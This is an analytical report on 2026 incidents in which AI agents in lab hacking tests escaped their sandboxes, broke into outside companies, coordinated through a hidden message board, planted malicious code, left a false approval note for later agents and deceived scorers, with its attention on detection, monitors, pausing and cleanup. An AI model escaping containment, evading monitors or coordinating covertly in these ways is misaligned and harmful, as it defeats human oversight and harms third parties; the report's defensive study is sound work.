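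Anthropic's review of its recent evaluations suggests that small gaps are common. It found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a system outside the sandbox being compromised. It found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to regularly test its research environments, because several seemingly unrelated changes can open a gap within days or weeks.

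### Making sure the task can be solved

Agents that can't complete a task as intended often look for another way, so Anthropic requires testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle. ExploitGym warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI later found that no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, despite many attempts. Some of these may just be very hard, so failed attempts don't establish whether a task is solvable. Testers can confirm that it is by running a working solution in the same environment that the agent will use.

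The agent also has to be able to reach its target. When Anthropic's internal research model could not reach its assigned fictional target, it looked for alternatives online. In AISI's case, some of the prompts led agents to believe wrongly that they could solve the task only by exceeding its scope. Testers therefore have to check the prompt and the environment together, and AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

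Training makes this much harder because labs use so many tasks. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as broken tasks, misconfigurations and openings for reward hacking. It reinstated the flagged environments only after repairing them. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer.

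Solvable tasks reduce the pressure on an agent to go out of scope, but they don't remove it. Some of AISI's agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed. A test of maximum ability also has to include tasks that are too hard for the model, and these may look much like impossible tasks to the agent.

### Writing limits as instructions

Anthropic asks testers to state in every prompt which targets and actions are in scope and which parts of the network the agent may use. They should phrase these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and avoid claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access".

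A claim of this kind can be worse than saying nothing if it is false, because the agent uses it to interpret what it finds. An agent that believes it has no internet access can reasonably conclude that any website it reaches is part of the simulation. Mythos 5 drew this conclusion when it published its malicious package. It didn't recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the identity of the sites it visited, and took this as a sign that the sites were simulated. It also treated the 2026 date on the systems as proof that the environment was staged. OpenAI's model at Irregular had also been told, falsely, that it had no internet access.

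An instruction not to use the internet applies even if the connection is open. An agent that finds a working connection then has a reason to stop, without having to work out whether the sites are real. The instruction also gives a monitor a clear rule to enforce.

The instructions have to cover what the agent does as well as which machines it uses. AISI's prompt listed networks and systems but left agents to judge whether they could create false identities or contact strangers. Irregular's instructions gave the target's name and its internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation.

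Anthropic thinks that its models would probably not have gone online if the prompts had clearly explained the scope. This is plausible for an agent that is mistaken about its surroundings, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real. Written limits make a test only slightly less realistic, so there is a good case for always including them. But AISI thinks that good containment should not depend on whether a model chooses to test its boundaries.

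### Which preparations would have worked

The table shows what would probably have happened in OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic's incidents at Irregular and AISI's incident if each preparation had been in place. The entries are judgements, since nobody has rerun the incidents to check.

| Preparation | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI | Against an unknown software flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
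| No internet access by default | Already the rule for these tests; agents got round it | Already the intention; the connection was open anyway | Would have prevented the incident | Fails if the flaw opens another path |
| Virtual-machine sandbox | Not enough, because agents could reach the store from inside | No effect | Already in place; no effect | Fails if the flaw is in the virtual-machine software |
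| Second, independent network layer | Would have worked if it also restricted the store | Would have worked if it blocked outside traffic by default | No effect on permitted traffic | Holds unless the agent can defeat both layers |
| No shared services or credentials | Would have closed the route | No effect | No effect | Holds against flaws in the removed service |
| Simple connection test | Would probably have missed the route | Would have revealed the open connection | Would have confirmed what AISI already knew | Fails |
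| Supervised escape attempt | Might have found the flaw first | Would probably have revealed the open connection | Little effect | May find the flaw, with no guarantee |
| Solvable tasks | Would have removed much of the motive | Would have helped where the target was unreachable | Would have helped in some runs | Leaves the flaw in place |
| Limits written as instructions | Uncertain; some agents knew they were out of scope | Would probably have helped | Might have helped | Works only if the agent obeys |

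Anthropic's incidents would have been the easiest to prevent, because a single attempt to load an outside page from the test machines would have shown that they could reach the internet. That check would not have helped AISI, which had opened its connection on purpose and needed to decide what agents could do with it.

OpenAI's case is harder because its agents used flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog, the developer of Artifactory, had known about. A network layer around only the sandbox would have let the agents' requests through, because the agents were allowed to use the store. The second layer would have had to control where the store could connect to interrupt the attack. Removing the store would have been more reliable, because the agents could not then have exploited any flaw in it.

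Testers can't remove the virtual-machine software, because every such sandbox needs it, and it may have unknown flaws of its own. Anthropic is having unreleased models attack the software so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. A later agent could still exploit any flaw they miss, and the tester would then depend on the outer network controls and on noticing the escape quickly.

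## Noticing that an agent has left its bounds and deciding to stop it

The harm an escaped agent can do depends on how long people take to notice and then stop it. Anthropic missed its agents' break-ins for months, but stopped its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs. OpenAI staff saw forbidden internet access at about the time it began in late May, but agents kept working, with one short interruption, until 19 July.

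### Where warnings come from

Network and security tools raise alerts when they detect unusual traffic or account activity. These alerts don't depend on what the agent writes, so an agent can't argue its way past them. But hacking tests constantly produce traffic that would be alarming anywhere else, which makes an alert easy to explain away. Even so, if the traffic went somewhere the test did not allow, or if nobody can tell whether it did, it is sensible to pause the run before tracing the traffic.

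An outage is a late and crude sign that an agent has left its bounds. OpenAI's package store failed on 4 July, after agents had controlled it for more than a week. When a service that agents can reach goes down, staff should treat the outage as a possible security incident until they know the cause.

Transcript monitors are AI models or fixed rules that read an agent's reasoning and actions. An offline monitor reads them after the agent has acted, so it can only limit further harm. A live monitor checks each action before it takes effect, so it can block the action and end the run. Anthropic now asks outside testers to use live monitors, give them the scope of the exercise, and end any run that violates it.

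Staff sometimes notice trouble while reading transcripts. They may understand it better than any automated tool, but they often can't stop the run. Their report therefore has to reach someone who can, with the same urgency as an automated alert.

Outsiders also notice what agents do, but they rarely know whom to tell. In AISI's incident, the GitHub user who spotted the malicious code posted a public warning, which reached the agent but not AISI. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package that Mythos 5 had published, but Anthropic learned of the episode only when it searched its own records weeks or months later. If a lab hears of an attack that resembles its own tests, it can search its logs for a connection and pause the tests that might be responsible while it looks.

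### OpenAI's warnings, May to July

OpenAI had at least five chances to notice what its agents were doing. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Signal | What the people who saw it knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Observation by an internal team | An agent was using the message board, and there were instances of disallowed internet access | Agents kept working |
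| 27 June | Security alert about a port sweep, a probe of many network entry points | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package store as a message board and as a stepping stone into the network | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 4–5 July | Outage, followed by a monitoring alert | Someone or something had gained administrator control of the store | Staff repaired the store, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
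| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure of a break-in | An attacker had entered a company whose services OpenAI used | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
| 19 July | Security alert about unusual account activity | The activity came from an ExploitGym run | Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

By the end of June, two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board, and both knew that agents were getting around network limits. But the leaders responsible for the 5 July response either did not know the board existed or did not understand what it meant. They treated the incident mainly as a compromised server and closed the known route to administrator access, unaware that agents in separate runs had been sharing methods for reaching the internet.

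The responders on 5 July also had information that the earlier groups lacked: they had found an unauthorised user account and software add-ons that let agents run commands on the store. The team that saw disallowed internet access in May could not have known about these, because agents gained administrator control only on 26 June. Each group had part of the explanation, and someone would have had to combine their observations to get all of it.

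*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological review of the 2026 incidents, draws on the idea from safety science that many disasters follow an incubation period, in which warnings accumulate without anyone recognising what they mean. The idea fits this sequence well, but it doesn't explain why the information wasn't passed on. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response. Its two accounts, published on the same day, differ on how clear the failure was. OpenAI writes in the technical report that the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the shorter account that they "should have".

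Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July gave OpenAI another chance to notice that its agents had left their bounds. OpenAI approached the company the next day as a possible victim and did not yet suspect its own agents. When the two companies compared evidence on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that it had found the address of OpenAI's package store during its investigation. OpenAI might have discovered the link on 17 July if it had searched its logs or asked which outside systems had taken part in the attack. The attack on Hugging Face was over by that date, but agents had not yet done their worst damage inside OpenAI.

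The alert that finally led to action came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. It flagged unusual account activity connected with OpenAI's own package store. OpenAI's monitoring had therefore caught an attack on OpenAI after missing the earlier one on Hugging Face.

Even then, the delay gave the agents time to gain more access. They read the 956 stored secrets at 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. They took full control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created another administrator account at 16:48. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. A pause within the first two hours would probably have prevented most of this.

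### The decision of 27 June

The advice on 27 June not to stop was the clearest error of judgement in the sequence, because detection had worked. A tool raised an alert, and responders investigated and correctly identified which evaluation was responsible and how the agents were misusing the store. But they apparently missed that agents had taken administrator control the previous evening.

OpenAI's technical report gives no reason for the advice, but several are plausible. A port sweep looks like normal work in a hacking test. The alert concerned traffic inside the research environment, and nobody had reported harm to an outsider. Stopping a large evaluation also wastes computing time and delays results.

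But besides the port sweep, the responders had found that agents in separate runs were exchanging messages and using the package store to reach other parts of the network. Both findings showed that the test's isolation had failed, whatever the agents did next. The absence of known harm was weak reassurance because the barriers meant to prevent harm were not working.

Stopping the run would have interrupted the agents two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, but it might not have prevented the break-in. When OpenAI interrupted its hacking tests in early July, agents found a new way out within a day of the restart. Stopping one evaluation would also not have undone what the model behind most of the attack had already learned in training. More importantly, stopping the run would have given staff a chance to investigate properly, with two more weeks to connect the port sweep to the disallowed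 internet access that colleagues had seen in May.

### AISI's quick stop and Anthropic's long silence

AISI's security team received an alert on the morning of 28 July, when data left a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some restrictions on GitHub. The team running the evaluation began reading the agent's transcript within minutes and found the malicious code change. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines.

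AISI responded much better than OpenAI did in June, but it also had an easier decision. Its staff had found an attack on a real public project, whereas OpenAI's responders had found misuse of an internal service. AISI also had far fewer runs to deal with.

AISI detected the agent's traffic partly by luck. It acknowledges that its general security monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and that it had no dedicated monitor watching the evaluation in real time. Tor traffic stands out on most networks. If the agent had used only ordinary connections, which AISI allowed, the alert might have come later or not at all.

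Anthropic's incidents triggered no alert at the lab or at its partner Irregular. OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review transcripts. It began on 23 July, found signs of internet access and stopped all its hacking evaluations that day. It identified three incidents the next day, but its search missed the set of transcripts containing the January incident. It came across that incident in August while gathering material for outside investigators.

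Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time. For most, it ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts, and sampling easily misses rare events. The July review covered 141,006 runs, six of which involved break-ins. If each run has the same chance *s* of entering the sample, the chance of sampling at least one of the six is 1 − (1 − *s*)⁶. This is about 6% for a 1% sample and about 47% for a 10% sample. Even when the sample includes a break-in, the reviewer must still recognise it.

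### How long detection took

The table shows the time from the first known unsanctioned action on an outside system to the first alert, and from that alert to the stop. For Anthropic, "alert" means when its own review found the problem. Some of the times are given as ranges because Anthropic dates those incidents only to a month.

| Case | First outside action | First alert | Stop | Action to alert | Alert to stop |
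|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from the first outside access | 26 May | 27 June | 19 July | 32 days | 22 days |
| OpenAI, after the restart | 8 July | 19 July | 19 July | 11 days | 0 days (about 5.5 hours) |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 28 July | 3 days | 0 days (within an hour) |
| Anthropic, earliest of the three incidents found in July | April | 23 July | 23 July | 84–113 days | 0 days |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | January | August | 23 July | At least 182 days | Tests had already stopped |

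OpenAI's figures depend on which events count as the start and the first alert. Counting from 13 May, when an agent with permitted web access used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a missing file, adds 13 days to the first delay. If the internal team's observation counts as the first alert, the first delay almost disappears and the second grows to about 54 days, so nearly all of OpenAI's delay would have come after someone had noticed.

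A same-day stop achieved less in Anthropic's case than in AISI's, because AISI interrupted agents that were still active, while Anthropic's runs from April had ended long before anyone looked. Stopping the tests in July protected possible future victims but did nothing for the existing ones. To interrupt a run that lasts a day or less, a monitor has to raise the alarm within hours.

### Would better monitors have caught them?

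OpenAI already had automated monitors reading agents' reasoning in many of its major training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in the evaluations where the July incident occurred. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite a relevant principle from crime prevention, that a guardian's presence somewhere in the organisation protects a target only if the guardian can intervene.

After the incident, OpenAI assessed its current monitoring system and said it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Agents first extracted confidential files from Hugging Face early on 11 July, so the page would have come by early on 10 July. That could have given staff time to protect Hugging Face. It might still have been too late for the Modal customer, because agents had broken into that customer's application on the morning of 9 July.

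OpenAI also tested auto-review, a feature of its coding product in which a second model checks actions that need elevated permissions. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tried.

Anthropic ran similar tests on its three main incidents and found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviours. The filters that ship with its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents, and the classifiers that screen autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. A new offline monitor, designed to find sabotage and extreme recklessness, caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5.

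The offline monitor accepted Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and so concluded that the agent was harming nobody. The same mistake caused both safeguards, the agent's own judgement and the monitor, to fail.

The live monitor may have done better partly because it checks for things that are easier to establish. It flags attempts to escape a test environment and any unexpected internet access, and it can do both without determining whether the websites are real. Judging harm requires first determining what is real, which Mythos 5 got wrong.

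A monitor that looks for an agent's own doubts would also miss many attacks. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran parts of the AISI incident in simulation with several models (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). In runs where a model attacked, it wrote about possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. They also found that Mythos 5 often continued an attack that it described, when asked separately, as harmful to real people.

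Anthropic showed individual tool outputs from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier reasoning, and they were much more likely to recognise a real system. A monitor that sees only the agent's actions and their results might likewise avoid being misled by the agent's explanations. But it would miss useful evidence in the reasoning, where OpenAI's agents were very open about trying to deceive the scorer. It would probably be better to use two monitors, one that reads the reasoning and one that doesn't, and to start a review if either raises an alert.

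Transcripts can also be inaccurate. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders see. The two findings may concern different records, but they are a good reason to check transcripts against network logs, which the agent does not write.

Another risk of monitoring during training is that a model penalised whenever a monitor objects to its reasoning may learn to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalising visible reasoning made it less useful for monitoring. Anthropic modified its live classifier for training environments to avoid rewarding evasion. It had earlier discovered that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which it tries to avoid for the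 same reason.

All these monitor tests were done in hindsight. The developers knew which runs had gone wrong and what to look for, and OpenAI used that knowledge to improve the monitors it ran on past runs. A future incident may look different. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for its result, and a monitor can catch every known incident by flagging far too much. Most importantly, these tests show whether an alert would have appeared, not whether anyone would have acted on it, and on 27 June the run continued after an alert appeared.

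### Pausing unless the alert is shown to be false

OpenAI's new rule addresses that last problem. The most severe alerts, such as those for crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If responders cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof of danger.

If this rule had applied to the 19 July alert and OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, the pause would have come by about 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets.

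The rule might not have changed the outcome on 27 June, when the responders did not doubt that the activity was happening but judged that it did not justify a stop. It would have done so only if "false positive" means that no boundary was crossed. If responders can also clear an alert by deciding that a real crossing is harmless, they could make the same mistake again. OpenAI is developing a framework that sets out which behaviours require escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Both had occurred by 27 June, so a clear list would have left the on-call staff less to judge.

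A monitor's false alarms can easily outnumber its real ones when incidents are rare. Suppose that 1 run in 10,000 goes seriously wrong, a monitor catches 95% of these, and it wrongly raises a severe alert in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary runs. Over 100,000 runs, it would raise about 9.5 true alerts and 100 false ones, so only about 9% of its alerts would be real. These figures are invented, but the first seems plausible because Irregular reported a rate of fewer than 1 incident in 10,000 advanced simulations.

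Whether pausing is still worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents and how much it causes. Let *p* be the share of alerts that are real, *H* the average harm that a pause prevents in a real incident, and *C* the harm that a needless pause causes. Pausing on every alert is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. With *p* at 9%, the harm prevented in a real incident has to be at least about ten times the harm caused by a needless pause.

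That condition seems easy to meet for a hacking evaluation. A needless pause wastes some computing time and staff hours and may delay a result. OpenAI's failure to stop in time led to a break-in at another company, and OpenAI had to rebuild parts of its research systems and halt major training work. Pausing a large training run wastes more, so the case for doing so depends more on an accurate monitor. Responders can also dismiss many false alarms within the 30 minutes, which means fewer needless pauses.

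The greater danger is that people who have cleared many false alarms will be inclined to clear the next alert too. Anthropic has seen reviewers wrongly dismiss warnings about flawed training environments, and it is tightening the criteria for dismissing them. OpenAI's requirement that responders establish a false positive "conclusively" guards against this to some extent, but it still depends on the judgement of engineers who may be tired. Reserving the rule for severe alerts helps, as long as the threshold isn't so high that it excludes early signs such as the port sweep.

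An agent can also do a lot in 30 minutes. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity, so even if everyone meets the targets, up to an hour could pass before a pause. On 11 July, Hugging Face's internal files began leaking three minutes after the agents uploaded their malicious dataset, which was too little time for any human review.

Anthropic's live classifier blocks a suspicious action and ends the task without waiting for a person, then alerts one. If the alarm is false, the tester loses one run and can usually repeat it. OpenAI is working towards automatic termination when nobody answers a page, and eventually towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. The two approaches work best together, with software stopping the individual run at once and people using the 30 minutes to decide whether every related run has to stop too.

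## Stopping the agents, cleaning up and starting again

Ending an agent's run does not remove the accounts, files and stolen passwords it has left on other machines. Whoever runs the test has to clean these up before a new agent starts, or the new agent may find them.

Responders first halt the runs and cut network access, so that nothing undoes the later work. They then revoke every credential the agents could have read, including those nobody has seen them use. They copy logs, files and disks before rebuilding the compromised machines or deleting what the agents left on outside services, because rebuilding and deleting destroy evidence. Finally, they lock down the models involved and set conditions for restarting. Several teams can do these jobs at once, but no new run should start until every job is complete.

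OpenAI went through this work twice in July 2026. The table draws on its technical report.

| Step | 5–7 July | From 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the runs | Interrupted hacking tests until 7 July | Stopped ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones |
| Cut network access | Took the package store offline, then limited the requests agents could make to its replacement | Denied sandboxes all outbound access at first; blocked the store and later removed it |
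| Revoke credentials | Revoked agents' credentials; stopped giving new workloads the shared login | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
| Preserve evidence | Kept the old store's storage | Kept copies of files that agents had placed on an outside service |
| Rebuild machines | Rebuilt the store | Reinstalled compromised machines; began rebuilding a server cluster, a database and storage |
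| Remove what agents left outside | None reported | Removed public files from the outside service |
| Lock down models | None reported | Locked the research model's weights; stopped its training and use, and those of its derivatives |
| Set conditions for restart | Blocked the known route to administrator access | Reviewed each type of work separately |

### What the repair of 5–7 July left in place

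The rebuilt package store, Artifactory, came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Agents used it to reach the internet less than 47 hours later.

The repair closed the flaw that had given agents administrator control in June, and they did not regain that control until 13 July, through a different flaw. But agents could get online without administrator control, and the repair left most of what they needed to do so in place.

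The store could still fetch material from the internet for agents. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed on 6 July, but agents later found requests that worked. Agents could also still leave one another messages. OpenAI acknowledges that the rebuild cleared the message board only as a side effect. Within 16 hours of getting online, agents had started a new board using a different feature of the store.

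Withdrawing the shared login did not shut agents out either. On 9 July, they obtained anonymous access tokens, valid for a year, from the rebuilt store. The models and the unsolved tasks had not changed, and the tests still ran without production safeguards.

OpenAI probably had the evidence it needed to see the wider problem, because the storage it preserved on 5 July came from the server that held the agents' messages. If staff had read those messages before restarting, they could have asked whether the repairs stopped agents from cooperating as well as whether the repairs fixed the server. OpenAI resumed testing after about two days, which left little time for such a review.

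### The shutdown of 19–29 July

In the first hours of 20 July, after they began stopping the ExploitGym runs, responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories in the store that agents had used for messages. At 00:55, they deleted an administrator account that an agent had created about eight hours earlier. OpenAI also removed ExploitGym from its list of available evaluations, which made it harder for staff to restart the evaluation by accident.

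Revoking access involved much more than deleting accounts. The 956 secrets that agents had read on 19 July included master keys for the package store and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder with such sensor credentials might be able to interfere with the tool meant to detect intrusions.

Preserving evidence helped OpenAI almost immediately. It copied, then removed, the files that agents had kept in a stranger's account at an outside storage service. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in. The match helped both companies realise that they might be investigating the same incident.

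The models took longer to lock down. OpenAI says it shut down all work with the research model's family and locked its weights on 23 July, but it also reports stopping training and use of the model and its derivatives on 25 July. On 28 July, OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. The next day, staff found another checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights from one point in training) from the same family still in light use.

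These dates suggest that OpenAI did not have a complete list of where the models were running or who was using them. A lab can't reliably shut down a model without such a list, and keeping one up to date is much easier than compiling it during an incident. OpenAI later moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

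### What outlasts a run

The clearest example is the key material that agents left in the package store. On 19 July, agents built on a different model used it to regain administrator access. The key material and code for using it were in a part of the store that anyone on the network could read. As OpenAI points out, agents that could create new administrator credentials did not need to keep a hidden program running on the server. Neither ending the original run nor deleting every administrator account would have helped unless OpenAI had also replaced the key.

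Shared notes had a similar effect during the attack on Hugging Face. The attack continued after many leading agents stopped on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues found that new agents joined the message board as OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. These agents didn't have to repeat the earlier work, because the results were already on the board.

AISI's agents left their material on public websites, including the accounts that later agents reused. Willison reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that lists other traces of the attack on the open-source project, including a planted bug report with hidden instructions, emails to both maintainers and five file transfers. The agent also left a fake automated message telling the next AI agent that the first agent's malicious change had been approved, which was false.

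A tester can wipe its own machines but needs outside help to clean up anywhere else. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agent had left there. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents used four accounts on four outside services, as well as public websites for sharing text and capturing web requests. The agents used two of the accounts only for reading, so there may have been nothing to remove from them, but their passwords still needed replacing.

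Other people can copy an agent's work before the lab removes it, even if the lab acts quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only to an internal channel, but got around its sandbox and posted code to a public contest for training a small language model quickly. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest, produced one of those entries. The code was a useful improvement, so the copying did no obvious harm. Malicious code could spread in the same way, and the lab would then have to trace the copies as well as the original.

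### Models that may have learned from the incident

An agent does not normally change its model's weights during an evaluation, but a model in training can retain a successful method even after staff delete every note about it. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had trained during the earlier misuse of the store, so its agents may have retained some of that behaviour when they restarted on an empty server.

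OpenAI responded by withdrawing the model and its derivatives. A model trained from another's weights can inherit its behaviour. Locking the weights away instead of deleting them lets investigators still run experiments on the model.

Labs can also return to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after it saw signs of reward hacking. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic changed the training environments before it resumed training, because the model could otherwise have learned the same behaviour again.

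Rolling back is easy if the lab notices the problem within days. It would have been much harder for OpenAI, whose agents had been leaving notes in the store since at least May. The lab also has to identify a clean checkpoint, and behaviour that increases gradually during training may have no clear starting date.

### How much to stop

Responders can stop a single run, a whole evaluation, every use of one model, or all work in the same environment. The choice should depend on what else the fault affects. If one task has a misleading prompt, it may be enough to stop the runs that use it. If a model behaves dangerously across tasks, its other uses need to stop too. If a barrier has failed, everything behind it is exposed, even if only one agent has got out so far.

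All of these faults were present at OpenAI in July. Blocking ExploitGym alone would have left other agents running, and agents in ordinary training had started the message board in May. Withdrawing only the research model would have left GPT-5.6 Sol in use, though it also took part in the attack. OpenAI therefore paused all use of its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

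Such a broad stop also halts a lot of harmless research, including safety research, but it need not last long. OpenAI fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then considered each type of work separately. It prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the new environments.

It is usually better to start with a broad stop and narrow it later, because responders know least about the cause at the start. AISI ended every run and disabled internal access to its most capable models before it knew how many runs had gone wrong. If it had stopped only the run that triggered the alert, other affected runs might have continued while staff read the transcripts.

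OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or task. It is also clarifying who can pause work and who can approve restarting it. This should help, although the tools can stop only work that someone has recorded correctly.

### Conditions for starting again

Anthropic briefly paused its internal hacking evaluations and paused outside tests of its unreleased models. Before restarting the internal tests, it deployed its live classifier, searched recent transcripts for containment failures and moved its high-risk sandboxes to stronger isolation. Outside tests resumed under the practices Anthropic now asks its partners to follow.

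These conditions are sensible, but at the end of August Anthropic was running its internal tests again while still working on misconfigurations that the transcript search had uncovered. The restart therefore depended more on the classifier, which provided some protection.

The company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It resumed most of this training with an adapted version of the classifier. Some environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand, and others waited for an updated classifier. Restarting in stages let safer work continue without setting one deadline for everything.

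OpenAI likewise required each type of work to meet conditions on its environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. Hacking evaluations other than ExploitGym did not get automatic clearance, even if they were lower-risk. For two weeks, the company also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. Monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the compute needed for the model use it covered.

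Labs can check new safeguards by replaying the situations in which a model previously misbehaved. OpenAI did this earlier in 2026, after pausing internal use of the long-running model that had posted to the public contest. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. That judgement is debatable, because in one missed case the model connected to other machines belonging to its user and tried to reach other employees' machines without a good reason. An agent that breaks into a wider network may begin in a similar way. Replays also cover only known failures, and a model may act differently the second time.

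The conditions OpenAI set in August did not prevent another containment failure. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, The Jakarta Post reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The model connected to another company's chatbot, according to *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

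This time, OpenAI tested the repaired environment by having its strongest models look for ways out, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October. After July, OpenAI had kept some network connections for logging, measurement and authentication. 凤凰网 reported that the models found weaknesses in nearly all of these services, which gave them limited routes to the internet. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and informed the suppliers.

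OpenAI then resumed training with internet access cut off, and plans to keep it off until it considers its safeguards sufficient. This is a much stronger basis for restarting than it had on 7 July, when it had blocked the routes it knew about. In the autumn, it also searched for routes it did not know about and removed the internet access that a missed one might expose.

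## Searching past runs and working out why the agents acted

After a lab stops its agents, it has to find out why they acted as they did and whether they had done anything similar before. It looks mainly in old transcripts, and a large lab has far more of these than its staff could read.

### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic's July search of 141,006 evaluation runs found three incidents but missed the January incident. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), the company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and relied on an agentic search, in which AI agents look for relevant records rather than reading every one. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access.

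After discovering that fourth incident in August, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training runs, many evaluations unrelated to hacking and the logs of helper agents. Anthropic first checked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

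This makes another obvious break-in unlikely, but such a search can still miss things because it covers only the records that someone includes. The first search left out relevant ones. Outside testers may also hold relevant records, as when AISI discovered what Mythos 5 had done in its tests. The first pass depended on visible signs of internet access, and an agent that gets online through an internal service, as OpenAI's agents did, might leave fewer of them.

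The second pass depended on Claude's judgement, and a model can accept another model's excuses, as Anthropic's offline monitor did with Mythos 5. The same monitor caught the internal research model's break-in, but probably only because that model eventually wrote about the harm it had caused. The monitor flagged nothing when it was given only the commands and their results. Anthropic's conclusion also does not rule out other incidents less serious than the four it knows about.

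Finding the four known incidents again is weak evidence that the search was accurate. A search with a 20% chance of missing each incident, independently of the others, would still find all four 41% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search. A harder test would be to plant artificial incidents of various kinds among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

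In its July account, Anthropic encouraged other labs to do similar reviews. OpenAI reviewed millions of past training and evaluation runs, but mainly to learn how its agents' behaviour had developed. It measured how common certain behaviours were at different points in training, whereas Anthropic was looking for break-ins. The two reviews are therefore a poor basis for comparing the labs' records. It is less clear how Meta and Google found their incidents, or how far either searched beyond the tests that Irregular supplied.

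### Impossible tasks and what training rewarded at OpenAI

In its review, OpenAI identified unsolvable or very hard tasks as a major cause of the agents' behaviour. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The agent that started the main board had worked out that it could never reach the flag through its assigned software flaw, because no other part of the program used the flaw's output.

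ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit as intended, according to Wijk and colleagues. If a similar share of the tasks cannot be solved as intended, models must have produced correct answers to at least 70 of those tasks, presumably by some other route. The estimate may instead be too high.

Participation in the message board also rose with reasoning effort, which controls how much a model can reason before it finishes. OpenAI had let some agents reason far more than its products allow. Longer runs give an agent more time to get stuck and more chances to find the board, so this result doesn't show that extra reasoning made the agents less scrupulous.

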